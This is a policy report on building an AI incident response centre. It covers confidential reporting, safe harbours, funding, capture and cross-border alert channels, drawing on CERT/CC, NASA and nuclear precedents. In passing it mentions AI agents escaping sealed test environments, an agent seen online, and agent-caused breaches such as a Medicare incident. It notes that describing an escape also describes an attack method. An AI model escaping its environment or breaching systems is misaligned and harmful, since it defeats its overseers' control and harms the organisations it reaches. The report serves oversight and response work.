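In early 2003 one of those researchers, the British firm NGS Software, stopped cooperating with CERT/CC. NGS had 11 employees and had published 49 security alerts the year before. A software maker told NGS that government departments had contacted it about flaws NGS had reported, although no patches were available. NGS then learned that CERT/CC had also shared six of its findings with paying sponsors, according to *Security Flaw Finder Severs Ties with CERT*. NGS co-founder Mark Litchfield asked CERT/CC to sign a non-disclosure agreement.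 CERT/CC refused, and NGS decided to deal only with software makers.

CERT/CC's manager, Jeffrey Carpenter, replied that the policy had been on its website for more than two years. He also told Fisher (2003), in *NGS Software to Cease All Future Work With CERT*, that the government expected industry to pay part of the cost. There was a reasonable case for warning companies that ran essential systems before warning the public, but CERT/CC had published its policy without making sure that the people who supplied the information understood it.

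Within weeks, in March 2003, someone using the name Hack4life leaked three confidential reports to a public mailing list. One described a flaw that MIT researchers had not planned to publish until June (McWilliams, 2003, *Leaked Bug Alerts Cause a Stir*). CERT/CC established that the text came from messages it had sent to software makers. About 50 software makers had access to all three reports (Fisher, 2003, *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process*).

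The source was therefore probably somebody with access to a software maker's copy, not a paying member of the alliance. But Litchfield told McWilliams that the leak showed how far anyone could trust CERT/CC. Once people suspect a centre of favouritism, they are likely to interpret its accidents as favouritism too.

The more people receive a report, the more likely it is to leak, even if each of them is careful. If each of 50 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With ten recipients, it is about 10%.

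CERT/CC considered changing its process after the leak, but its disclosure policy still includes sponsors among those who may receive information before publication, along with software makers, experts and critical infrastructure sites that it believes are at risk. An AI centre should send early warnings only to organisations that can fix the problem or protect themselves from it, whether or not they pay. Before reporters send sensitive details, the centre should also tell them who will see the report.

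### China's 48-hour rule

People also hesitate to report a flaw if they think a government will use it to attack somebody. Since September 2021, China has required companies to tell its industry ministry about security flaws in their products within 48 hours of learning of them, often before a patch exists. The rule also bars them from sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

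That November an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software, and told the volunteers who maintained it. CERT/CC would have wanted the engineer to do this first, because the maintainers could write the patch. But the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

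The evidence that Chinese hackers use these reports is circumstantial. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) noted that groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and judged that this probably reflected the rule's first full year. *Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), an Atlantic Council report, traced how reports could pass from the ministry to organisations with ties to Chinese intelligence and the military. Neither shows that hackers learned of a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report. The increase may also have come from hackers getting better at finding flaws themselves.

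Suspicion alone changed how other companies behaved. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft had stopped giving sample attack code to members of its early-warning programme in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. These members would instead receive a written description when the patch came out.

Western centres could face similar suspicion. The American practices of October 2026 invite developers to report control incidents to the NSA, which also breaks into foreign computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. There is no public evidence that either has misused a report about an AI incident. But a developer that explains how its agent escaped from a sealed environment is also describing a method of attack. The law should bar a centre from passing such details to anyone who would use them for attacks,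 and an outside inspector should check that the centre complies.

### NASA's aviation reporting system

American aviation has been more successful at persuading people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

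In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of near misses. It soon recognised that pilots would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no authority over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. It has since received about two million, including around 100,000 a year in recent years.

Reporters give their names so that NASA's analysts can call them with questions. The analysts then remove the identifying details and send back the part of the form with the name on it. NASA alerts the FAA and others to hazards and puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database.

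The FAA may not use a report made to NASA, "or information derived therefrom", in enforcement. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation.

This second protection does not apply if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or showed that the pilot was not competent. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

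The number of reports is good evidence that pilots trust the system, but weaker evidence about safety. Some people report minor slips mainly to get immunity, and voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens. The FAA still learns about hazards it would otherwise have missed, and gives up few serious enforcement cases in exchange.

An AI centre could not copy all of NASA's system. When an agent is still running, staff have to call the developer and the victim repeatedly, so they need to keep the names. So few companies train frontier models that a report may identify its source even without a name. NASA's system mainly protects individuals, whose licences are at risk, while an AI incident is more likely to lead to a fine for the company. An engineer may fear their employer more than the government.

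NASA's model fits the near misses that developers would report monthly. A neutral body could collect the reports, ask follow-up questions, remove the names and publish the patterns it finds. Employees could use the same channel without going through their company's lawyers.

### The FTC's inquiries

A US regulator is already asking American AI developers about their incidents. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it does not have to wait for an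 AI law.

The FTC has a legitimate reason to ask questions, because consumers deserve an investigation if a company told them its agents were under control while its own staff knew otherwise. But the White House task force wants developers to report incidents immediately, and one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also chairs the FTC. A developer's lawyer would want to know whether a report to the task force could end up in the FTC's file.

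Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Responders need these facts, but a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to prove negligence would need them too. A company could therefore report quickly but say very little.

So far there is no clear sign that the inquiry has stopped developers from disclosing incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both made new disclosures in September and October, after it had begun, but they chose what to publish. The first test will be whether they volunteer something like OpenAI's sighting of an agent online in May.

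### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress dealt with a similar fear among victims of cyber attacks in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* summarises the main protections. The law gives companies that follow its procedures some protection from liability when they share information. It also limits how far that information can be disclosed to the public or used by regulators, and lets companies keep legal privilege over it.

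The law has been an unreliable basis for a long-term promise. It expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but it lapsed again on 30 January 2026. President Trump signed a retroactive extension on 3 February, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). That extension ended in September, and the current stopgap runs only until 11 December.

Companies kept sharing despite the lapses. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) notes that sharing continued in the autumn of 2025, although companies had to reassess the legal risks. This suggests that established relationships can survive a gap in the law. A new AI centre would not have such relationships, so a developer would probably be more cautious about making its first call.

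Associations of infrastructure operators argue that AI threats make it urgent to renew the cybersecurity information-sharing law (Geller, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

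Even a permanent renewal would leave much of an AI centre's work unprotected. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as an attacker's internet addresses or the software flaw it exploited. Under this definition, Hugging Face could have shared the traces its attacker left. OpenAI would have had much less protection for an account of which employees saw an agent online in May and what they did about it. The visa applications, which involved no break-in, probably fall outside the law altogether.

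### Whether a safe harbour shields negligence

The safe harbours that GovAI and Hersman propose would limit how far officials could use a company's good-faith report against it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose a related protection for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for testing models in good faith.

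One objection to protecting voluntary reports is that a careless company could escape the consequences of a failure by reporting it. Supporters reply that the law can protect the report while still holding the company responsible for its conduct. Whether this works depends on what officials are allowed to do with a report after reading it.

Suppose a developer's carelessness has caused an incident that could lead to a $10 million fine, and officials have a 20% chance of discovering and proving it without the developer's help. This percentage and those below are invented.

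| The developer's choice | Chance that officials prove the case | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 20% | $2 million |
| Report without any protection | 90% | $9 million |
| Report, if officials cannot use the report as evidence but can follow it up | 60% | $6 million |
| Report, if officials can use neither the report nor anything they find because of it | 20% | $2 million |
| Report and receive an amnesty | 0% | $0 |

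An amnesty weakens a company's reason to be careful, because it removes the fine however careless the company was. A rule that stops officials from using the report, or any evidence it leads to, against the company avoids this problem. The company faces the same risk from officials as if it had stayed silent, so it has the same reason to be careful, and other people get the warning.

US law on cyber incidents comes closer to the third row. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require many companies to report attacks within 72 hours, once the government finishes the rules. As Poireault (2026) explains in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, the law will keep a company's report out of enforcement actions, but it will not shield the underlying incident or answers that officials obtain by subpoena. The law also protects drafts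 that a company writes solely to prepare its report. Regulators can still demand the original logs and e-mails, and they could use a report to work out which ones to ask for.

A broader rule that protected everything following from a report would require officials to prove that their evidence came from an independent source, as American prosecutors must after compelling testimony under immunity. They could have done this in the Hugging Face case, because the victim's own records contained the name of an OpenAI server. It would have been much harder in the Medicare case, where nobody outside OpenAI had noticed the breach, so the rule might have worked as an amnesty.

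A smaller fine avoids this problem. In the example, officials who could follow up a report had a 60% chance of proving their case. If the law cut the fine by two-thirds for companies that reported promptly, the expected fine would be 60% of $3.3 million, or $2 million. The company would lose nothing by reporting, and officials could still establish what it had done wrong.

The objection is stronger when the law already requires a report. If a company would have reported anyway, a safe harbour that lowers its expected fine from $9 million to $2 million weakens its reason to be careful. Protection should therefore be broadest for near misses that a company could have kept secret. When an incident has harmed someone outside the company, prompt reporting should reduce the penalty but not remove it. NASA's system makes a similar distinction by excluding accidents.

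A company should also lose its protection if it lies, reports late without a good reason, or leaves a known fault in place. If OpenAI had reported the May sighting under such a rule, the report itself would have been protected, but a regulator could still have used the company's ordinary records to examine the decision to resume testing after the outage in July. The protection should never prevent the centre from telling victims what they need to know to repair their systems. Victims should also still be able to sue using their own evidence.

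A response centre cannot create a safe harbour by itself, because its promise would not bind the FTC, a state attorney general or a private plaintiff. Congress could bind all of them by law. Until it does, the FTC could at least state in writing that it will not request reports made to the centre or use them to choose whom to investigate. Ferguson can raise this at both the FTC and the task force before the new reporting process opens.

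## Host institution, funding and capture

Anyone who relies on a centre's promise of confidentiality also relies on its host organisation and its funders. A new centre can start much sooner inside an existing organisation, which already has offices, a payroll and staff with security clearances, but it is then exposed to that organisation's other interests.

### Six possible hosts

| Host | What the centre gains | Main conflict |
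|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | Staff who know the models and already deal with developers | May have to investigate its own tests, and needs developers' goodwill |
| Cyber agency | A staffed phone line and contacts at infrastructure operators | May have to report failures in its own defences |
| Intelligence or defence body | Classified intelligence, cleared staff and secure rooms | Can use what developers report for its own operations |
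| University or federally funded research centre | A quick start, technical staff and no power to punish | Sponsors' wishes and the host's own research |
| Industry association | Direct lines to developers' engineers | The companies under investigation pay for it |
| Independent statutory board | Legal powers and some protection from dismissal | Slow to create, and politicians still appoint its members |

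A safety institute offers the best access to models. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the institute has no regulatory power, so developers can stop giving it access. A centre hosted there might hesitate to criticise a company whose next model its colleagues wanted to test. The centre should also name an outside investigator in advance, with the right to read the records without asking permission, so that it doesn't have to investigate its own host after an incident like the institute's test of July 2026.

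Victims are more likely to call a cyber agency, because hospitals, utilities and police forces may already know its number. But such agencies often defend government networks too, as CISA does in the United States. If an AI agent got into one of those networks, the centre might have to announce that its host's defences had failed.

An intelligence agency is the host most likely to know whether a foreign government has stolen a model, but it could also want to exploit the flaws that developers report. The NSA built a hacking tool, EternalBlue, around a flaw it had found in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years before it told Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but thieves already had the tool. They published it in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around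 the world, including some in British hospitals. An agency could be just as tempted to keep secret how an AI agent escaped a sealed environment.

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious industry host. Its member companies pay for it, so a centre there could be funded quickly, but it would be hard to trust with an investigation of a member. If the Forum's six members in 2025 paid equal shares, a member that quit over a public warning would reduce its income by 17%.

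A statutory board has the strongest formal protection, but the statute may not prevent a dismissal. By law, the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board serve five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the President may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump nevertheless dismissed one of them, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown had to challenge the dismissal in court. Members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no statutory basis, were removed even more easily that year. A statute helps, but a centre should not wait for one before it starts taking calls.

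### CERT/CC's contracts

CERT/CC has always depended on government contracts. Its host, the Software Engineering Institute, is a federally funded research and development centre, a privately run body that does long-term work for a government sponsor, in this case the Department of Defense. In 2015 the department gave Carnegie Mellon a five-year renewal of its contract to run the institute, with an option for five more years and a ceiling of $1.73 billion.

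Federal contracting rules give these centres unusual access to government and suppliers' data, including trade secrets. In return, the centres must act objectively, avoid conflicts of interest and not compete with private companies. These terms suit a body that must handle rival developers' secrets. But a centre must also disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, which must review at least every five years whether it still needs the centre.

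These arrangements gave CERT/CC more stability than independence. It belonged to an institute large enough to survive the loss of one client, and it has outlasted several changes of sponsor and government. But it had much less control over its role. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security created a government team, US-CERT, in partnership with CERT/CC, and US-CERT gradually took over much of the national work. The attack on Tor grew out of research that the Defense Department had paid for. CERT/CC's search for private money in 2001 led to the dispute over paid early access.

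A research centre of this kind still looks like the best first host for an American AI centre. It can pay more than the civil service, it cannot fine anyone, and the institute in Pittsburgh already has an AI response team. A civilian department would be a better sponsor than the Pentagon, which buys AI models and has its own uses for security flaws. Congress should make an exception to the disclosure rule so that the sponsor cannot ask who reported an incident.

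### When a single funder wavered

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. The non-profit company MITRE has run the programme since 1999, and CISA pays for it. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months at the last moment.

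The service never stopped, but its users had learned how fragile it was. Some board members announced a CVE Foundation, which would move the programme to a non-profit with more than one funder. The following month, the EU's cybersecurity agency opened a vulnerability database it had already been building. A second database is a useful backup, but rival numbering systems could bring back the confusion CVE was meant to end.

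Congress took up the problem a year later. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to write CISA's responsibility into law after the "contracting fiasco". Officials warned against rules that could keep the programme from adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A law would settle who is responsible, but the programme would still depend on one agency's budget unless the law also brought in a second funder.

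The Multi-State ISAC fared worse. It shares threat information among American state and local governments and helps them during attacks. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it, and federal money had let towns and school districts join for free. CISA cut about $10 million of yearly funding in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the non-profit on 30 September. For a time, the Center for Internet Security spent more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep services going, then began charging members.

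Membership fees would be a poor way to fund an AI centre. A state government knows it will face cyber attacks and can budget for help, but few organisations expect trouble from somebody else's AI agent. Small organisations would also be the first to drop out, and they have the fewest other sources of help.

CISA, which paid for both programmes, was shrinking too. Greig (2026) reports in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left or lost their jobs since the start of the Trump administration. The acting director planned to hire 300 people, but the White House's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more posts and cut over $700 million. Industry leaders and local officials told a senator they had noticed "reduced responsiveness and support".

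The people who left included David Stern, the driving force behind a programme that warned organisations of impending ransomware attacks. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, the head of vulnerability response, was to follow. Losses like these hurt a response centre more than the drop in headcount alone would, because much of its value lies in staff who know whom to call. The drop in headcount also matters, since a centre that lost five of 16 desk staff could keep only two of its three desks open all the time.

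Nobody outside CISA knows exactly how much the cuts have weakened the agency. In September House Democrats introduced a bill that would make it assess its workforce the way the armed forces assess theirs (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). In November the nominee for director, the Palantir executive Michael LoSapio, avoided senators' questions about budget and staffing, according to Geller's *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (2026). CISA has the right contacts for an AI centre, but in late 2026 it would be a risky place to put one unless the centre had its own funding and staff positions.

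### What the safety institutes have to spend

Congress gave the US safety institute, CAISSI, up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. That would pay for at most 40 people at $250,000 each, including overheads. A desk staffed day and night would take nearly half the budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes the institute as "tiny", with no permanent leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

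Britain's AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year (about $89 million). A round-the-clock desk would take about 5% of that funding. The institute has more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for it in October 2026. Even so, The Star reports that most staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many gave up far larger pay packages at AI companies.

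In June, the House science committee advanced a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for the American institute from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress must still appropriate the money, usually one year at a time.

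### How long a reserve lasts

Suppose a centre costs $30 million a year, gets 80% of that from one source and has $6 million in reserve. If that source stops paying, the centre loses $2 million a month, and its reserve can cover the shortfall for three months.

In general, a centre with a yearly budget *B*, a reserve *R* and a share *s* of its income from the source that stops can carry on unchanged for

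12*R* / (*sB*) months

Cutting the largest source's share of funding from 80% to 40% would double the time the centre could operate after losing that source, from three months to six. If the share stayed at 80%, the centre would need a reserve of $24 million to last a full year.

A three-month reserve would cover a delay in funding but not a permanent loss. The US government shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days, and a funding interruption of that length would use about $2.8 million of the reserve. The Multi-State ISAC had about six months between its first funding cut and the end of its federal agreement, but it could not replace the money without charging its members.

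The centre can last much longer if it plans what to drop. The remaining 20% of its income is $6 million a year, and a three-desk watch costs $4 million to $4.75 million, so it could keep answering the phone indefinitely if it gave up most of its investigators. If reducing the staff took two months, the centre would spend $4 million of its reserve before it reached the smaller budget. Managers should set the date for starting cuts in advance, because they will be tempted to wait for good news until the reserve is gone.

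### Other ways to pay

**A levy on developers** could fund the centre. US law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses. The same approach would be cheap for AI developers. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split a $30 million annual budget equally, each would pay $5 million a year. A better levy would depend on revenue or on the computing power used in training, so that smaller developers paid less. It should never depend on the number of incidents a company reports, since companies could then save money by not reporting them.

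A levy does not necessarily protect the centre from politicians. Congress still decides each year how much the nuclear regulator may spend, so a shutdown could stop the fees from reaching it. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors in the United States, is better protected because it collects a fee directly from listed companies and brokers. Fees also don't stop an organisation's own managers from cutting a particular service, as happened with the nuclear regulator's night watch.

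Advance funding can keep a public body running during a government shutdown. Congress approves most spending on veterans' health care a year ahead, so the hospitals stay open. The Federation of American Scientists wants similar protection for its proposed enlarged safety institute, with a five-year authorisation, a multi-year appropriation on a separate budget line, and a GAO review after three years. The separate line matters most if the centre sits inside a larger agency, because it makes the money harder for the host to move elsewhere. But a legislature can cancel money it has already approved. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting used to get its funds two years in advance. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion of them, and the corporation began to close.

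**An endowment** is much harder to take away. The Crop Trust, an international organisation based in Germany, pays for seed collections from a fund that governments and other donors built up. If an AI centre could safely spend 4% of its fund each year, it would need $750 million to cover annual costs of $30 million. Few governments would pay 25 years of costs upfront, before seeing whether the centre worked. Endowing only the watch desk would take $100 million to $119 million, which a group of governments or foundations might consider.

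**Several governments** can also fund the centre jointly. The International Atomic Energy Agency charges its members according to an agreed scale, and the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget. If its largest source provided 25% of its funding, the centre in the example would last 9.6 months on the same $6 million. But each government may expect a say in what the centre does, and some will pay late.

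The most practical funding mix for a first national centre is probably half from a levy and half from a multi-year appropriation. If either were lost, the centre would still have $15 million a year and a reserve that would last nearly five months. This works only if the centre collects the levy itself, because if both halves depended on the same annual vote, they would stop together.

### Capture by industry

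Capture means that a public-interest body starts to favour the interests of those who fund, host or supply it. Developers can gain influence over a response centre through funding, but also because they supply its models, employ the experts it wants to hire, and may offer its leaders their next jobs.

HM Treasury is putting £100 million into Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This may be a good deal for pathogen research, but a response centre should pay the normal price for the models it uses. It might have to recommend withdrawing one of them, and the company could respond by threatening to end its credits.

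Personal interests also need strict rules. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the AI Security Institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute, which has turned out to be very costly for him. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, concerns a harder case. Matt Clifford had taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah saw a "clear conflict of interest" and asked the government whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by recusal (stepping aside from particular decisions).

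Conflict-of-interest rules for the head of a response centre should cover incidents at competitors of the head's employer, as well as at the employer itself. There are so few frontier developers that an incident at one is commercially important to all the others. A director employed by one developer could step aside from its cases and still gain from publicising a competitor's. Junior specialists on loan are a smaller problem, but managers should also keep them away from cases that involve their employers' direct rivals.

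A body can take industry money and stay independent if no company can choose what its money pays for. The Health Effects Institute has studied air pollution from vehicles since 1980. It usually gets half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from vehicle makers, while separate scientific committees oversee the studies and review the results. A response centre could also split its funding between government and industry and keep funders from influencing its findings. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary funding, because a company that disliked a finding could not stop paying.

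### Capture by a security service

A security service gains influence mostly through secrecy. If it classifies an incident, the centre may be unable to warn victims who lack clearance, and outsiders cannot tell whether the service was responding to a real danger or wanted to exploit a flaw. AI safety and intelligence work are already closely linked. The AI Security Institute's interim director was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, and The Star reports that the institute shares some of its research only with certain agencies and companies. There are good reasons for both the appointment and the restricted sharing, and neither is evidence of capture.

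The main protection here is the legal ban on using reports for attacks, enforced by an outside inspector. The centre also needs control over its own warnings. Its records should be unclassified unless someone gives a written reason, and it should have a set deadline for sending details of a flaw to the developer that can fix it, even if an intelligence agency would prefer otherwise. It should log each report it passes to such an agency so the inspector can trace what happened to it. Multi-year funding would not reduce this kind of capture, and could make it worse if the money came from a secret budget.

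### Capture by the government of the day

Politicians can influence a centre without changing the law, by leaving posts vacant, dismissing its leaders or asking to see findings first. ABC News, citing two former officials, reports that the White House recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office. By August the institute had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why. Critics worry that officials could soften its findings to please the technology industry. If they did, the institute would be captured by industry as well as by the government.

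Others argue that being closer to the President could bring the institute more attention and money. A response centre does need to be able to reach the head of government in an emergency, but it can do so without needing permission to publish its warnings. The law should give the centre's director a fixed term, list the allowed grounds for dismissal and let the director publish without political clearance. A minister who blocks a warning for security reasons should have to tell a legislative committee within days.

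These protections have limits. The accounting board has its own income, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, and the commission removed the chairman in June 2021. Brown's dismissal from the transport safety board shows that a President may ignore even explicit grounds for removal. Such rules mainly make interference slower and more visible, which is still better than informal requests that outsiders never hear about.

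Britain's institute is part of a government department, so ministers could put similar pressure on it. So far it has kept publishing unwelcome findings, including those about its own failed test. In late November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A response centre could make unwelcome findings harder to withhold by committing to publish a first account of every serious incident within 30 days, with sensitive details removed. If an account did not appear, journalists and legislators would know which incident to ask about.

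## Incidents that cross borders

An AI agent can break into a hospital in Uruguay from a rented machine in Ireland, using a model that a company in California trained and runs. Uruguay's officials can investigate at the hospital but have no power over the machine or the company. The United States has no law designed for stopping a model. If the model is on sale in Europe, the European Commission may have the clearest power to restrict it, although it sits in Belgium, which has no other connection to the case.

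The Medicare breach involved only two countries, both close allies, and OpenAI's warning still went to a public inbox. Most countries have no frontier developer and fewer American contacts than Australia has.

### The US–China incident line

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Two years later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold such talks again (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

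During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States added a communication line for AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, promises a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" in a single sentence. The White House statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "SI" instead of "AI".

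US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named out-of-control agents among the main risks and spoke of an emergency hotline with China, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). In November he described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to serious incidents, and said he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

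In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. Neither government has published a definition of a serious incident or a deadline for reporting one. The two militaries are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that both wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Human involvement in those decisions is useful, but it won't help a bank find out whose agent is in its network.

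Bessent's idea is that each side would warn the other about its own models. This would work if an American agent escaped during a test and reached a Chinese company, provided the developer had noticed. It wouldn't help with an attack by an unidentified agent, because neither government would know it had anything to report. American officials also seem unlikely to use the line after a theft of weights if they suspect the thief is Chinese.

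It matters who answers the line, because taking a call is a political act between ministers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Duty officers could build that habit by exchanging test messages every week.

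The United States and Russia set a precedent in 2013, when they agreed to send warnings about cyber incidents through centres that already exchanged nuclear notices day and night. Their computer emergency response teams (CERTs) would share technical details. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The message arrived, but it is unclear whether it had any effect.

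### Safety institutes and the EU's AI Office

In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes. The members have tested models together and compared methods. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

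The network would be useful in an emergency because its members' staff understand models and many of them know each other. The May 2024 Seoul statement that led to it mentioned monitoring AI incidents. But members did not commit to answering calls at night, and several of the institutes have no power over developers. China was not a founding member, and neither were most of the countries where victims might be. Australia's institute was a member, but the network did not give it an early warning of the Medicare breach.

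The EU's AI Office has only weak links with American bodies. In 2024 it agreed to exchange scientific information with the US safety institute, but this is not an arrangement for passing on urgent reports. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that protects it. This provision probably does not cover the US institute, which is not a regulator. After the Hugging Face breach, the AI Office got its information from OpenAI.

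### FIRST and the 1986 nuclear convention

FIRST, which began with eleven teams in 1990, now has more than 700 in over 100 countries. A new team needs two existing members to sponsor it, and a sponsor visits to check how the team works and protects information. Members get mailing lists, a directory of contacts with encryption keys, and an annual conference where they meet the people they may later have to call. FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show who may read a message, from "red" for the named recipients only to "clear" for anyone.

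The forum makes a stranger's request more likely to be believed, though it doesn't direct anyone's response. Similar trust helped Estonia when its networks were attacked in 2007, although it came through a different closed group, one for network engineers. Three members who happened to be in Tallinn for a conference vouched for the head of Estonia's CERT to operators abroad, who then blocked attacking machines at his request within hours.

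FIRST, an American non-profit bound by American law, has had more trouble with politics. It suspended Huawei in 2019 because of US export restrictions, and every Russian and Belarusian team in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Attacks on and from the suspended members' networks continued. An AI forum built the same way could lose its Chinese members just when the others most needed to reach them.

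The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident takes the opposite approach and puts a duty on governments. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union took about 68 hours to announce it. By then, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had already detected the radiation. Governments adopted the convention five months later, and more than 120 states have joined.

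If an accident has released or may release radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety, a member must "forthwith" tell the affected states and the IAEA the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then give them the information they need to limit the harm, such as measurements and weather data. Each member names a contact point that is available at all times. The IAEA passes the information on and runs exercises, the simplest of which check that the contact points answer.

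This has produced a working list of contacts, and AI has no equivalent. The system worked as it should after the earthquake in Japan in January 2024, when the IAEA and Japan completed their exchange within hours. It worked less well after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The IAEA's director general flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for faster and fuller information, and the agency had no clear role in analysing what it received until its members added one later that year.

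The convention's worst failure came in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium and no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and each state judges whether its own accident is significant enough to report.

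| | FIRST | 1986 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who talks to whom | Technical teams | Governments, through named contact points |
| Duty to report | None | Yes, if the accident could affect another state's safety |
| What the recipient learns | Whatever the sender chooses to share | Time, place, nature and likely spread |
| Main cause of delay | The two teams don't know each other | The government hesitates to admit the accident |
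| Known failure | Suspensions of Huawei, Russian and Belarusian teams | Nobody reported the 2017 ruthenium release |

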